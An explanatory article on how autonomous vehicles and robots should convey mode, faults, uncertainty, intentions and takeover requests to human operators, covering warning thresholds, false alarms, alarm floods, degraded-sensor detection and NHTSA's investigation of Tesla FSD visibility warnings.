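# How autonomous machines should report status, faults and intentions to their human operators

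## What a machine has to tell its operator

An autonomous machine does part of its work without step-by-step human control. Examples include cars that steer themselves on motorways, delivery robots, assembly-line arms and driverless shuttles. Nearly all of them still have an operator, a person who is responsible for the machine and supervises it, corrects it or takes over from it. The operator may be inside the machine, beside it or watching it on a screen in another city. Operators depend on status messages, which report a machine's present condition, mode or activity, whether or not anyone has to act. A warning is a message that something may cause harm unless the operator notices or acts.

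Engineers and psychologists first studied these messages in control rooms and cockpits, where the operators were trained professionals. With automated cars, the general public has to understand such messages too. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulations require clear guidance for users on how such a system works and what its limits are, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, by the FIA, a federation of motoring clubs. The FIA adds that a vehicle's technical ability to drive does not guarantee that an everyday driver will know how to operate it safely.

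Here, a message or behaviour is "legible" if the operator can readily understand it. The term also has a narrower sense in robotics. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) defines legibility as a robot's ability to express its intentions through the way it moves.

### Four operators

What an operator needs to know depends on which part of the job the machine does. For road vehicles, the usual scheme is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. It runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A Level 1 system steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system (partial automation) does both while the driver watches the road throughout. A Level 3 system (conditional automation) drives and watches the road within set limits, and the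 driver must take over when asked. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures within its limits, so no one has to be ready to take over. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

A driver supervising partial automation needs to know whether the system is steering now, what it cannot handle on the road ahead, and that the driver is responsible the whole time. The driver should already be watching the road, so a message may only have to direct their eyes to the right place.

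A driver on call at Level 3 starts with much less information. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, says this driver has no duty to monitor the road or the system but must always be available to resume driving. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, describes a car driving itself through congestion when emergency crews start sending traffic down an exit. The car prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. That person needs a request they cannot miss, and needs to know how much time is left, the reason for the request, and enough about the scene to start driving. Under J3016, they are also expected to respond to evident vehicle failures, such as a burst tyre, without any request.

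These roles describe what the design expects of a person, whatever that person is actually doing. SAE International points out that a driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver. The scheme also has no intermediate roles. One of its drafters told the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus". In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016 and found a gap between the clarity it offers and what those people understand.

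Plainer wording helps operators understand their role somewhat better. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed 37 people videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. One group saw descriptive names such as "Automated Mode", with short reminders of the person's duties for most systems. The other saw marketing-style names such as "Ultimate Pilot" and no reminders. The first group identified their own role correctly 73% of the time, the second 50%. Both groups had read an explanation of the roles minutes earlier, yet even the first group got about a quarter of the answers wrong. The groups did not differ reliably on which side activities each system permits, such as napping or watching a film (53% against 44% correct). The participants all worked for a German road research institute and watched the videos at a computer. Because the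 names and reminders changed together, the results can't separate their effects.

A worker beside a robot wants to know where the arm will go next, whether a motionless robot has finished or only paused, and whether it has detected that someone is standing there. In a position paper with no experiment, Mazzola and colleagues argue that a robot needs to interpret people's actions as well as make its own understandable. They also caution that too much disclosure can overwhelm people. The worker probably wants two or three facts at a glance, and the technician who repairs the robot wants the rest.

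Someone supervising a vehicle remotely cannot feel its brakes or look out of its window. DGITM (2024), a French transport authority, quotes the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, under which a "remote intervention operator" helps from a distance while the system keeps driving. French rules also distinguish the operator who carries out an intervention from a supervisor who checks that the procedures are followed. Either may look after several vehicles, and so needs to know which one has a problem, what decision it needs, and what it will do while it waits.

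### Five kinds of message

Most of what these operators need falls under five headings. The wording and figures in the examples are invented.

| Kind of message | What it conveys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Which tasks the machine does now and which the person does | "Steering assistance on. Keep watching the road." |
| Fault or degraded state | What has failed, or what the machine can no longer do reliably | "Rear camera blocked. Automatic parking unavailable." |
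| Uncertainty | How far to rely on the machine's estimate | "Object on track, possibly a person." |
| Intention | What the machine will do next | "Turning left after the tram." |
| Request for action | What the person must do, and by when | "Take over driving within 10 seconds." |

One event can call for several of these reports. Mud on a sensor is a fault, but it also makes the machine's estimate of what lies ahead less certain and may cause the machine to slow down. If the mud stays, a person may have to drive. If the designer has the machine report only the fault, the operator has to work out the other three, possibly while the machine is moving fast.

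Some problems occur without any fault for the machine to report. Slides on the website of the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, list hardware failure, software failure, and cases where the automation doesn't perform as the person expects because the person misunderstands what it is doing. In those cases every component may be working, and only messages about mode and intention can help. The most common form of this problem is mode confusion, in which an operator is wrong about which mode is active or what it does.

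### From detection to action

For a message to be useful, the machine must detect the condition, decide to report it and present the report. The operator must then notice the report, understand it, decide what to do and act in time.

Take an invented case in which every figure is an assumption. A driverless pallet truck loses half its braking power 24 seconds before the last moment at which a stop command can keep it off a loading ramp. A remote supervisor has a stop button. The chain can break in seven places:

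1. The truck has no sensor for brake temperature and never detects the loss.
2. It detects the loss, but the software files it in the weekly maintenance log.
3. It sends a message to a tab that the supervisor does not have open.
4. The message appears on the main screen while the supervisor is busy with another truck.
5. The supervisor reads "BRK DEG 2" and takes it for a reminder to book a service.
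6. The supervisor understands, but lets the truck finish its delivery because the last six such messages came to nothing.
7. The supervisor decides to stop the truck and presses the button too late.

In every version, the truck rolls down the ramp into a parked lorry, but the fixes have little in common. Depending on the version, the fix is a sensor, a line of software, a screen layout, a staffing plan, better wording, fewer false alarms or more time.

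In the last version, the supervisor acts too late even though nobody does anything wrong. Suppose the truck needs 4 seconds to confirm the fault and display it. The time budget, which is the interval between a warning and the moment when it is too late to act, is then 20 seconds. The supervisor takes 8 seconds to notice the warning, 5 to understand it, 4 to decide what to do and 5 to reach the button, a total of 22. If the truck had confirmed and displayed the fault in 1 second, the same supervisor would have had a second to spare.

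The reliabilities of the seven links also multiply. If each link works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). A perfect sensor as the first link would raise that only to about 74%. Real links are not independent, since an operator who has stopped believing a machine's messages is slower to notice them and less inclined to act on them. The calculation still shows why a team can spend heavily on detection and see little change in accidents.

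### Why supervision is hard

Operators are less able to catch and handle faults than designers tend to assume, and automation is part of the reason. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues this using industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer couldn't automate, which are mostly watching the machine and stepping in when something goes wrong.

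Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a source for only about half an hour when very little is happening. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer was installed because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, operators cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

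Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who takes over may overshoot and make the plant oscillate around its target. Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, and the process is probably already behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than usual to control. The most successful automation may therefore need the most spending on operator training, because operators rarely have to step in.

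Bainbridge also saw that a control system can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, and so advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". If a failure runs its course within a few seconds, a request for help will reach the operator too late to be useful, however it is worded. For such failures, Bainbridge says the machine must respond reliably by itself, and if it cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

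The paper argues from other people's studies, and its half-hour limit applies to displays where almost nothing happens, unlike a busy road. Later work has mostly supported the argument, often using the concept of situation awareness. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces the formal definition to the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who in 1995 defined it as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. The pallet truck's supervisor might see its speed but not realize that it is braking weakly, and so fail to foresee what will happen on the ramp.

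*Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) revisits Bainbridge's paper after forty years and restates what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. A more reliable machine can still be safer overall. Suppose one machine fails 100 times a year and its operator catches 90 of the failures, while a better one fails 10 times and its operator catches 5. If every missed failure causes an accident, accidents fall from 10 to 5, but each failure is five times as likely to cause one. The machine's messages have to work for these rarer failures, which the operator is less likely to catch.

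Operators also misjudge how much they have missed. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies which found that people's estimates of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with their measured awareness. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported greater complacency. Operators often don't know when they need information, so they can miss it if a display shows it only on request.

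### Trust that matches the machine

Trust partly determines how closely operators watch a machine and whether they act on its messages. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, but an operator can trust a system without relying on it, for example when there is no time to switch it on.

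Lee and See call trust calibrated when it corresponds to what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities and distrust falls short of them. Since an observer can see only what operators do, calibrated trust here means reliance that matches how well the machine performs in the current situation. Suppose a car handles 99 of 100 motorway merges in dry weather and 80 of 100 in heavy rain, and its driver watches equally lightly in both. The driver's trust may be about right on average, but it is far too high in the rain. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. Messages about uncertainty and degraded states are largely meant to correct this.

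Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for the ways people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on a machine beyond what it can do, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that could have helped, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

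Better messages do not automatically prevent both overreliance and disuse. A designer who fears another Royal Majesty will be tempted to report every doubtful reading, but Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They trace many of these alarms to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and missed warnings without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

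## Deciding when to warn: false alarms, misses and thresholds

A machine can rarely detect a hazard with certainty. It relies on evidence such as a brake temperature, a radar echo or a score from image-recognition software, and harmless situations sometimes produce readings that look dangerous. The designer therefore has to choose a threshold, the strength of evidence at which the machine warns. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, sorts the results into hits (warnings about real hazards), misses (real hazards with no warning), false alarms (warnings when there is no hazard) and correct rejections (no warning when there is no hazard).

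The hit rate, H, is the share of hazardous situations in which the machine warns. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of safe situations in which it warns. Lowering the warning threshold raises both rates, so to raise H without raising F, the designer needs better sensors or better software.

### Why most warnings can be false

An operator who hears a warning wants to know how likely it is to be true. That also depends on the base rate, p, which is the share of all situations that are hazardous. A fraction pH of situations are hazardous and set off a warning, while a fraction (1 − p)F are safe and set one off anyway. The chance that a given warning is true is therefore

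pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Suppose the hazard is present in 1 situation out of 1,000, and the machine has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 situations there are 100 hazards, and the machine warns about 95 of them. It also warns in 999 of the 99,900 safe situations. Only 95 of its 1,094 warnings are true, or about 9%, because safe situations far outnumber hazardous ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 49%. Raising the hit rate to 100% instead would add only 5 true warnings and leave the share at about 9%.

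Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that most warnings would be false alarms, even though engineers had developed systems with high detection rates and low false alarm rates.

Silence from the same machine is far more informative. In the first version of the example, a hazard is present only about 1 time in 20,000 when the machine gives no warning.

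A designer also needs to know whether a supplier's false alarm rate is per reading, per trip or per hour. If a car checks for obstacles ten times a second and the readings are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per reading produces a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. In practice, false alarms would be less frequent because readings a tenth of a second apart usually resemble each other.

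### Setting the threshold by cost

One way to choose the threshold is to compare the expected harm of warning with the expected harm of staying silent, given the machine's evidence. The expected harm of warning is the probability that the situation is safe multiplied by the harm of a false alarm. The expected harm of staying silent is the probability of a hazard multiplied by the harm of a miss. The machine should warn when the expected harm of staying silent is greater.

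Bayes' rule turns this into a test of the evidence. The odds of a hazard start at p/(1 − p). The evidence multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is with the hazard than without it. The machine should warn when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose the pallet truck's brakes fade on 1 trip in 1,000, a false alarm costs £20 in delay and a miss costs £20,000. These figures are invented. The right-hand side is then 999 × 0.001, or about 1, so the truck should warn as soon as a reading is even slightly more probable with fading brakes than with sound ones.

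The table compares that threshold with two higher ones over 100,000 trips, 100 of which involve fading brakes. It assumes that readings from healthy brakes and fading brakes form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that a threshold with a 95% hit rate has a 1% false alarm rate.

| Threshold | Hazards caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are true | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
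| Set by the formula | 98 | 2,350 | 4% | £94,000 |
| Higher (F = 1%) | 95 | 999 | 9% | £120,000 |
| Highest (F = 0.1%) | 81 | 100 | 45% | £380,000 |

With the same sensor, cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% means missing 19 hazards out of 100. To keep the 95% hit rate as well, the truck would need a better sensor.

The formula's best threshold produces 24 false alarms for every true warning, assuming the supervisor acts on all of them. The highest threshold becomes the best choice if the supervisor acts on every warning there but on fewer than about 85% at the formula's threshold, ignoring true and false warnings at the same rate. The formula's biggest gap is that it treats each warning as a separate event, although false alarms affect how the supervisor responds to later warnings.

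It also leaves out time. Jones describes the trade-off for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. Waiting for better evidence leaves the driver less time to identify the hazard and react, but an earlier warning is more likely to be unnecessary, either because the sensor was wrong or because the situation resolves itself.

The base rate also varies. If fading brakes were ten times as common on trips down a long ramp, the truck should warn at a tenth of the usual likelihood ratio there. The value of a warning also depends on what the operator already knows. A research plan published by the Volpe Center, an American transport research institute, proposed delaying a forward collision warning when the driver is already paying attention to the vehicle ahead.

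### How false alarms change behaviour

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. The name comes from *Cry Wolf* (1984), in which Breznitz reported laboratory experiments on fear and self-protection. Volunteers received three successive warnings of a coming shock and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. The volunteers faced a personal threat and had plenty of time, whereas an operator often has other work to do and only seconds to respond.

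Researchers usually separate two operator responses to warning systems, which Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when a warning comes, and reliance is carrying on as normal when none does. A pilot with an indicator for carburettor ice, which can stop the engine, complies by dealing with the ice when the light comes on, and relies on the indicator by not checking for ice while the light is off. Logically, compliance should depend only on how often warnings are true, and reliance only on how often there is no hazard when the warning is off, so false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

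People only partly follow this logic. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students who looked for a visual signal with help from a warning indicator partly adjusted to how valid the indicator was, but kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the two responses more directly. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. For the others, a synthetic voice announced failures either perfectly, with 32 false alarms and no misses, or with 32 misses and no false alarms. The researchers told participants which kind of error to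 expect.

| Group | Average time to report a failure | Time after a true warning |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect aid | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Aid with misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
| Aid with false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

The group whose aid missed failures answered its true warnings as fast as the group with the perfect aid. The group whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long, and was slower and less accurate than people with no aid. This group still paid attention to the warnings. They eventually agreed with 93% of the true ones but only 35% of the false ones, which suggests that they were checking the gauge before they answered.

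The false alarms also damaged reliance. This aid never missed a failure, so when it was silent, the students could safely have ignored the gauge. Yet they tracked the target worse during those silences than the group with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once and may come to see the whole system as unreliable. They also point out that this group heard far more warnings, which may themselves have been distracting.

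In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones. They reported that frequent false alarms drew participants' gaze towards the instruments the alarms concerned and away from their other tasks.

These results don't justify a general rule that false alarms are worse than misses. Dixon and colleagues had about eight people in each group, and the aid with false alarms gave a warning in 72 of the 80 trials. The difference in tracking between the false-alarm and miss groups was not statistically reliable. The experiment measured speed and accuracy, and did not weigh the harm of a missed failure that ends in a crash.

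Other studies, several of them reviewed in Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), suggest the opposite. In one, Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots watched for conflicts with other aircraft while doing a tracking task. They did better on both tasks when an alerting aid gave four false alarms for every miss than when it gave equal numbers of each. In another, by Gérard and Manzey (2010), participants running a simulated chemical plant reacted more strongly to misses than to false alarms.

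Schuler also combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. People more often followed warnings without checking as the share of true warnings rose (a standardized slope of 0.74), and more often relied on silence as silence became more trustworthy (0.89). They checked more often when the automation did worse. The reliability of silence affected checking somewhat more than the reliability of warnings did, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In Schuler's own experiment, participants adapted to the two kinds of reliability independently, as Meyer's theory predicts. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, tested the same idea, and Schuler lists it among the studies in which false alarms affected responses to both warnings and silence.

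Some of the disagreement may come from whether people can check a warning. In four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), which Schuler summarizes, the share of true warnings ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check the warnings, many ignored nearly all of them, but only when at most half were true. When participants could look at further information, they ignored far fewer warnings, even if looking took more effort. A heavier workload led them to ignore warnings again. An operator may therefore tolerate many false alarms if they have a camera view and time to look at it.

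Designers sometimes quote a reliability of about 70% as the point below which an aid is worse than no aid. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon's (2007) synthesis of 20 studies. Hazards are far more common in laboratory studies than in real life, so the figure is a poor guide when hazards are rare. The machine in the first example is right in 99% of situations, yet 91% of its warnings are false.

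In the recent article *The Crying Wolf Effect in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy*, researchers discuss their clinical comparison of two systems that highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. Both systems were highly sensitive, but one gave fewer false alarms. Doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 50.4% of patients with that system, 43.4% with the other, and 44.3% with no system. The researchers attribute the difference to alarm fatigue, which fits the laboratory results, but the two commercial systems may differ in other ways.

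### When many warnings arrive at once

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. Process engineers use "alarm" for a warning that requires the operator to act. The main guidance comes from the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their targets.

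| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | more than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for a long time, such as 24 hours) | fewer than 5 (ISA, IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |

The EEMUA figures come from the third edition of its guide, which the fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has since replaced. The target is one alarm in ten minutes because an operator is expected to need about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators may be able to keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes for short periods if the alarms are simple, but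 real floods often reach hundreds in ten minutes and last for hours.

The standards also limit how many alarms can be labelled urgent. About 80% should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Engineers find this hard to follow because each can argue that their own alarm matters. Hills, in a dissertation for the University of Southern Queensland, compared two companies' alarm records with the standards and found that they tended to assign high priority too often, on average five to six times as often as the standards recommend. If a third of alarms are labelled urgent, the label no longer helps an operator choose between them.

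A single fault can set off many alarms, and according to the IChemE Safety Centre, a common mistake is to show causes and their effects at similar priority. Designers can group alarms by cause and suppress those that follow inevitably from a fault the operator already knows about. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) describes two suppression techniques. One changes alarm settings with the state of the equipment, so that low pressure in a pump that is switched off causes no alarm. The other temporarily removes the expected alarms after a shutdown and leaves the most relevant ones.

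Suppression can also hide a second problem. If the mobile network fails while one operator is supervising 30 delivery robots, each robot might report a lost connection, an uncertain position, a failed map update and an emergency stop, producing 120 alarms in under a minute. A grouped alarm could read "Network lost. 30 robots stopped." But if one robot has stopped on a tram crossing, the operator needs a separate alarm for it, because someone has to go and move it. A reasonable rule is to suppress an alarm only if it wouldn't change what the operator does.

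The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* argues that, besides reducing the number of alarms, companies should check whether their high-priority alarms help operators understand what is going on.

### What carries over to robots and vehicles

The base-rate calculation applies to any machine that looks for rare hazards. The IChemE Safety Centre says the alarm limits are for process industries with central control rooms, and that other industries should adjust them.

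A remote supervisor of a fleet is the closest match. Suppose each of the 30 robots checks once a minute for a person in its path. With a false alarm rate of 1% per check, the supervisor would get 18 false alarms an hour, or 3 in ten minutes, which is in the "poor" range even without any real problems. At 0.1%, the supervisor would get about 2 an hour, leaving room for 4 other alarms within the target of 6 an hour. The number of false alarms grows with the number of robots, so a rate that was acceptable in a trial with five robots may be far too high for a fleet of fifty.

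A limit that assumes ten minutes per warning has little meaning in a car, because a driver can't spend that long on one. Drivers can usually check a warning by looking at the road, which should make them less likely to ignore it, but checking takes time. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, people whose aid gave false alarms took about 1.3 seconds longer to answer a true warning than people with a perfect aid. At 108 km/h, a car covers 38 metres in that time. The delay in a real car could be shorter or longer, since people in the experiment had to read an awkward gauge rather than look at the road.

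Drivers also see some false alarms as more reasonable than others. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) distinguishes random alarms that the driver can't interpret from unnecessary alarms, which are triggered by situations that fit the software's definition of a hazard but not the driver's. For example, a driver who gets an unnecessary warning about a car already turning off the road ahead can see what caused it, while a driver warned on an empty road can't. A team that counts both kinds together as false alarms won't know whether to repair a sensor or raise a threshold.

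When a person works beside a robot, the designer can often avoid choosing between false alarms and misses by having the robot slow down on weak evidence of a hazard and sound a warning only on strong evidence. Slowing delays the work a little but requires no action from the worker. Graded alarms, which show how likely the hazard is, also avoid a single threshold.

### Signs of a badly set threshold in the logs

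A machine's logs can show that a warning threshold is too low long before an accident happens. The signs include operators dismissing warnings faster than anyone could read them, muting sounds, turning off a warning at the start of every shift, and responding more slowly to true warnings from month to month. Control rooms let operators "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited time, and the IChemE Safety Centre treats the number of shelved alarms as a measure of how well the alarm system is working. It also recommends looking for alarms that switch on and off repeatedly. These often come from faulty hardware or a missing delay in the software, which an engineer can fix without changing the threshold.

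Suppose that in one month a supervisor receives 600 warnings of an obstacle on a robot's route, and camera footage confirms 18 of them, or 3%. The supervisor dismisses 480 within one second, and the typical response time to a real obstacle rises from 4 seconds in the first week to 9 in the last. The team should compare how often the supervisor quickly dismissed true and false warnings. If the rate was about 80% for both, the warnings have stopped influencing what the supervisor does. If almost all the quick dismissals were of false alarms, the supervisor is probably using the camera view to identify them, and the main harm is the interruption.

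A threshold that is too high is harder to spot than one that is too low, because a miss leaves no warning in the log. The team has to search for collisions, emergency stops and sudden interventions by the operator, then check whether a warning came first. The team needs to count both false alarms and misses, and regulators have begun to ask for the figures. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, asks Tesla for true and false positives and negatives from its software for detecting poor visibility.

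## Announcing faults and lost capability in time

A warning threshold is only as reliable as the sensor it depends on, and fog, dirt, ice or a broken part can impair a sensor during a journey. The machine is then in a degraded state, meaning it still runs but can no longer do part of its task reliably. Before it can tell the operator, it has to detect the loss, often with the impaired equipment itself.

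### How a machine detects that it is impaired

Engineers mainly use self-tests, comparisons between sensors, measures of image quality and confidence estimates.

A self-test checks a component against what the designer knows in advance. When a delivery robot starts up, its computer can confirm that each sensor has power and responds, feed a known signal into a circuit and compare the output with the expected result, and reject physically impossible readings. A brake temperature of −200 °C, for example, suggests a broken wire. Self-tests are good at finding dead hardware, but a camera blinded by a low sun passes all of them because its electronics are working.

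Comparing sensors can reveal errors that self-tests miss. If one speed sensor gives 30 km/h and another gives 50 km/h, at least one is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. With a third sensor, the machine can use the two that agree. This works only if the sensors fail separately. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a trip. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors fail together on about 3 trips in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables all three at once, such as ice, all three fail together on about 100 trips in a million. Adding a fourth sensor of the same type would hardly help, but adding a different type can. Fog and glare affect radar much less than cameras, for example, which is one reason to use both.

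Software can also measure properties of the camera image, such as its contrast, its sharpness and the share of pixels that are pure white. But a grey road under a grey sky has low contrast even on a clear day. A better check compares what the camera detects with what it normally detects. If it usually finds lane markings 100 metres ahead and now finds them only 40 metres ahead, visibility has probably fallen. This check is less useful on an empty road with no markings, where there is little to compare.

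Object recognition software usually gives each object it detects a confidence score, and a general fall in these scores can be a sign of trouble. But an object the software misses has no score, so a foggy road with an undetected lorry on it can produce the same output as an empty road. This is the most dangerous way for a sensor to fail, because the output looks normal and triggers none of the machine's checks.

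Some problems need no announcement because the machine can fix them. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA counts a condition as "reduced visibility" only if the vehicle cannot clear it. The vehicle may be able to deal with rain by using its wipers, darkness by using its headlights, and a bright light by changing the exposure.

### What to do after detection

Once a machine has detected a fault that it can't fix, the designer has four main options.

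| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and inform the operator | The machine doesn't need the lost function at present | The operator has forgotten the message by the time the function matters |
| Reduce speed or function | The machine can still work safely within tighter limits | The operator doesn't know about the new limits |
| Ask the operator to take over | The operator is ready and has enough time | The operator responds too late or not at all |
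| Stop safely | Nobody can take over in time, or the machine cannot continue | The machine stops somewhere dangerous |

A delivery robot that loses its rear camera can tell its supervisor and keep driving forwards, with reverse disabled. If it loses its front camera on a pavement, it should probably stop. On a tram crossing, stopping could be the worst choice, so the robot needs enough spare capability to move slowly off the tracks before it stops. The designer has to build that in beforehand, for example by adding a short-range sensor with its own power supply.

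The level of automation limits the choice of response. A Level 4 vehicle has to handle its own failures, so a request for help can't be its only response. Designers of partially automated cars can't rely on the driver for everything either. A driver who is watching the road closely may not realize that the car's cameras are blinded, because the driver's own view may be fine.

Reducing speed without an explanation can also mislead. Bainbridge warned about control systems that compensate for a failure until it is beyond control. Similarly, if a car slows from 110 to 90 km/h because its sensors detect less, the driver may assume from the smooth ride that all is well. With a short message during the slowdown, the driver would know that the car is near its limits.

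A machine can also use these options in sequence. It can slow down at the first sign of trouble to allow more time for the later steps, request a takeover if the trouble continues, and stop if nobody answers.

### From detection to braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stopped lorry when glare blinds its cameras. The times and braking rates below are assumptions.

| Step | Time | Distance |
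|---|---|---|
| The car recognizes that its cameras are impaired | 2 s | 60 m |
| The car issues an alert | 1 s | 30 m |
| The driver notices, understands and starts to brake | 3 s | 90 m |
| The car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² | 5 s | 75 m |
| Total | 11 s | 255 m |

The general formula for the distance is

v(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v²/2a

where v is the speed, a is the braking rate and the three times are the delays before braking. The braking distance here is 30²/(2 × 6), or 75 metres. The delays use up the other 180 metres, so they are the best place to look for improvements. Recognizing the problem one second sooner saves 30 metres. Better brakes that slow the car at 8 m/s² save only about 19.

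Slowing down while alerting the driver saves more distance than either. If the car starts slowing gently, at 2 m/s², as soon as it recognizes the problem, it is travelling at 22 m/s when the driver brakes four seconds later. The total distance falls from 255 metres to about 204.

The same formula gives a speed limit for poor visibility. If the lorry is only 150 metres away when the glare begins, the car must be travelling at about 70 km/h or less to stop in time.

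Small differences in when an alert comes also greatly change its value. The impact speeds below assume the same driver and brakes, and no slowing by the car itself.

| Time to reach the lorry when the alert appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 3 s or less | 108 km/h |
| 4 s | 84 km/h |
| 5 s | 48 km/h |
| 5.5 s | 0 |

If a driver takes 3 seconds to respond, an alert 3 seconds before a collision leaves no time to brake and doesn't reduce the impact speed, although a quicker driver might still steer away. An alert 5.5 seconds ahead would prevent the crash. The two alerts would look the same in a log that records only whether the car gave one. Assuming a 3-second response is optimistic, because some drivers take much longer to take over.

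### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The largest public dispute over such warnings concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a partial automation system. NHTSA alleges that FSD fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its cameras and fails to warn the driver appropriately. The agency has not concluded that the system is defective.

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. At that stage NHTSA described the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

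On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed the evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person was killed and one injured, and had narrowed the alleged defect to how Tesla's FSD detects its degraded state and warns the driver. According to the closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, where the system detected nothing or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

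The system under investigation dates from mid-2021, when Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Tesla then developed software to detect degraded vision and sent it to new and existing cars. It began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash.

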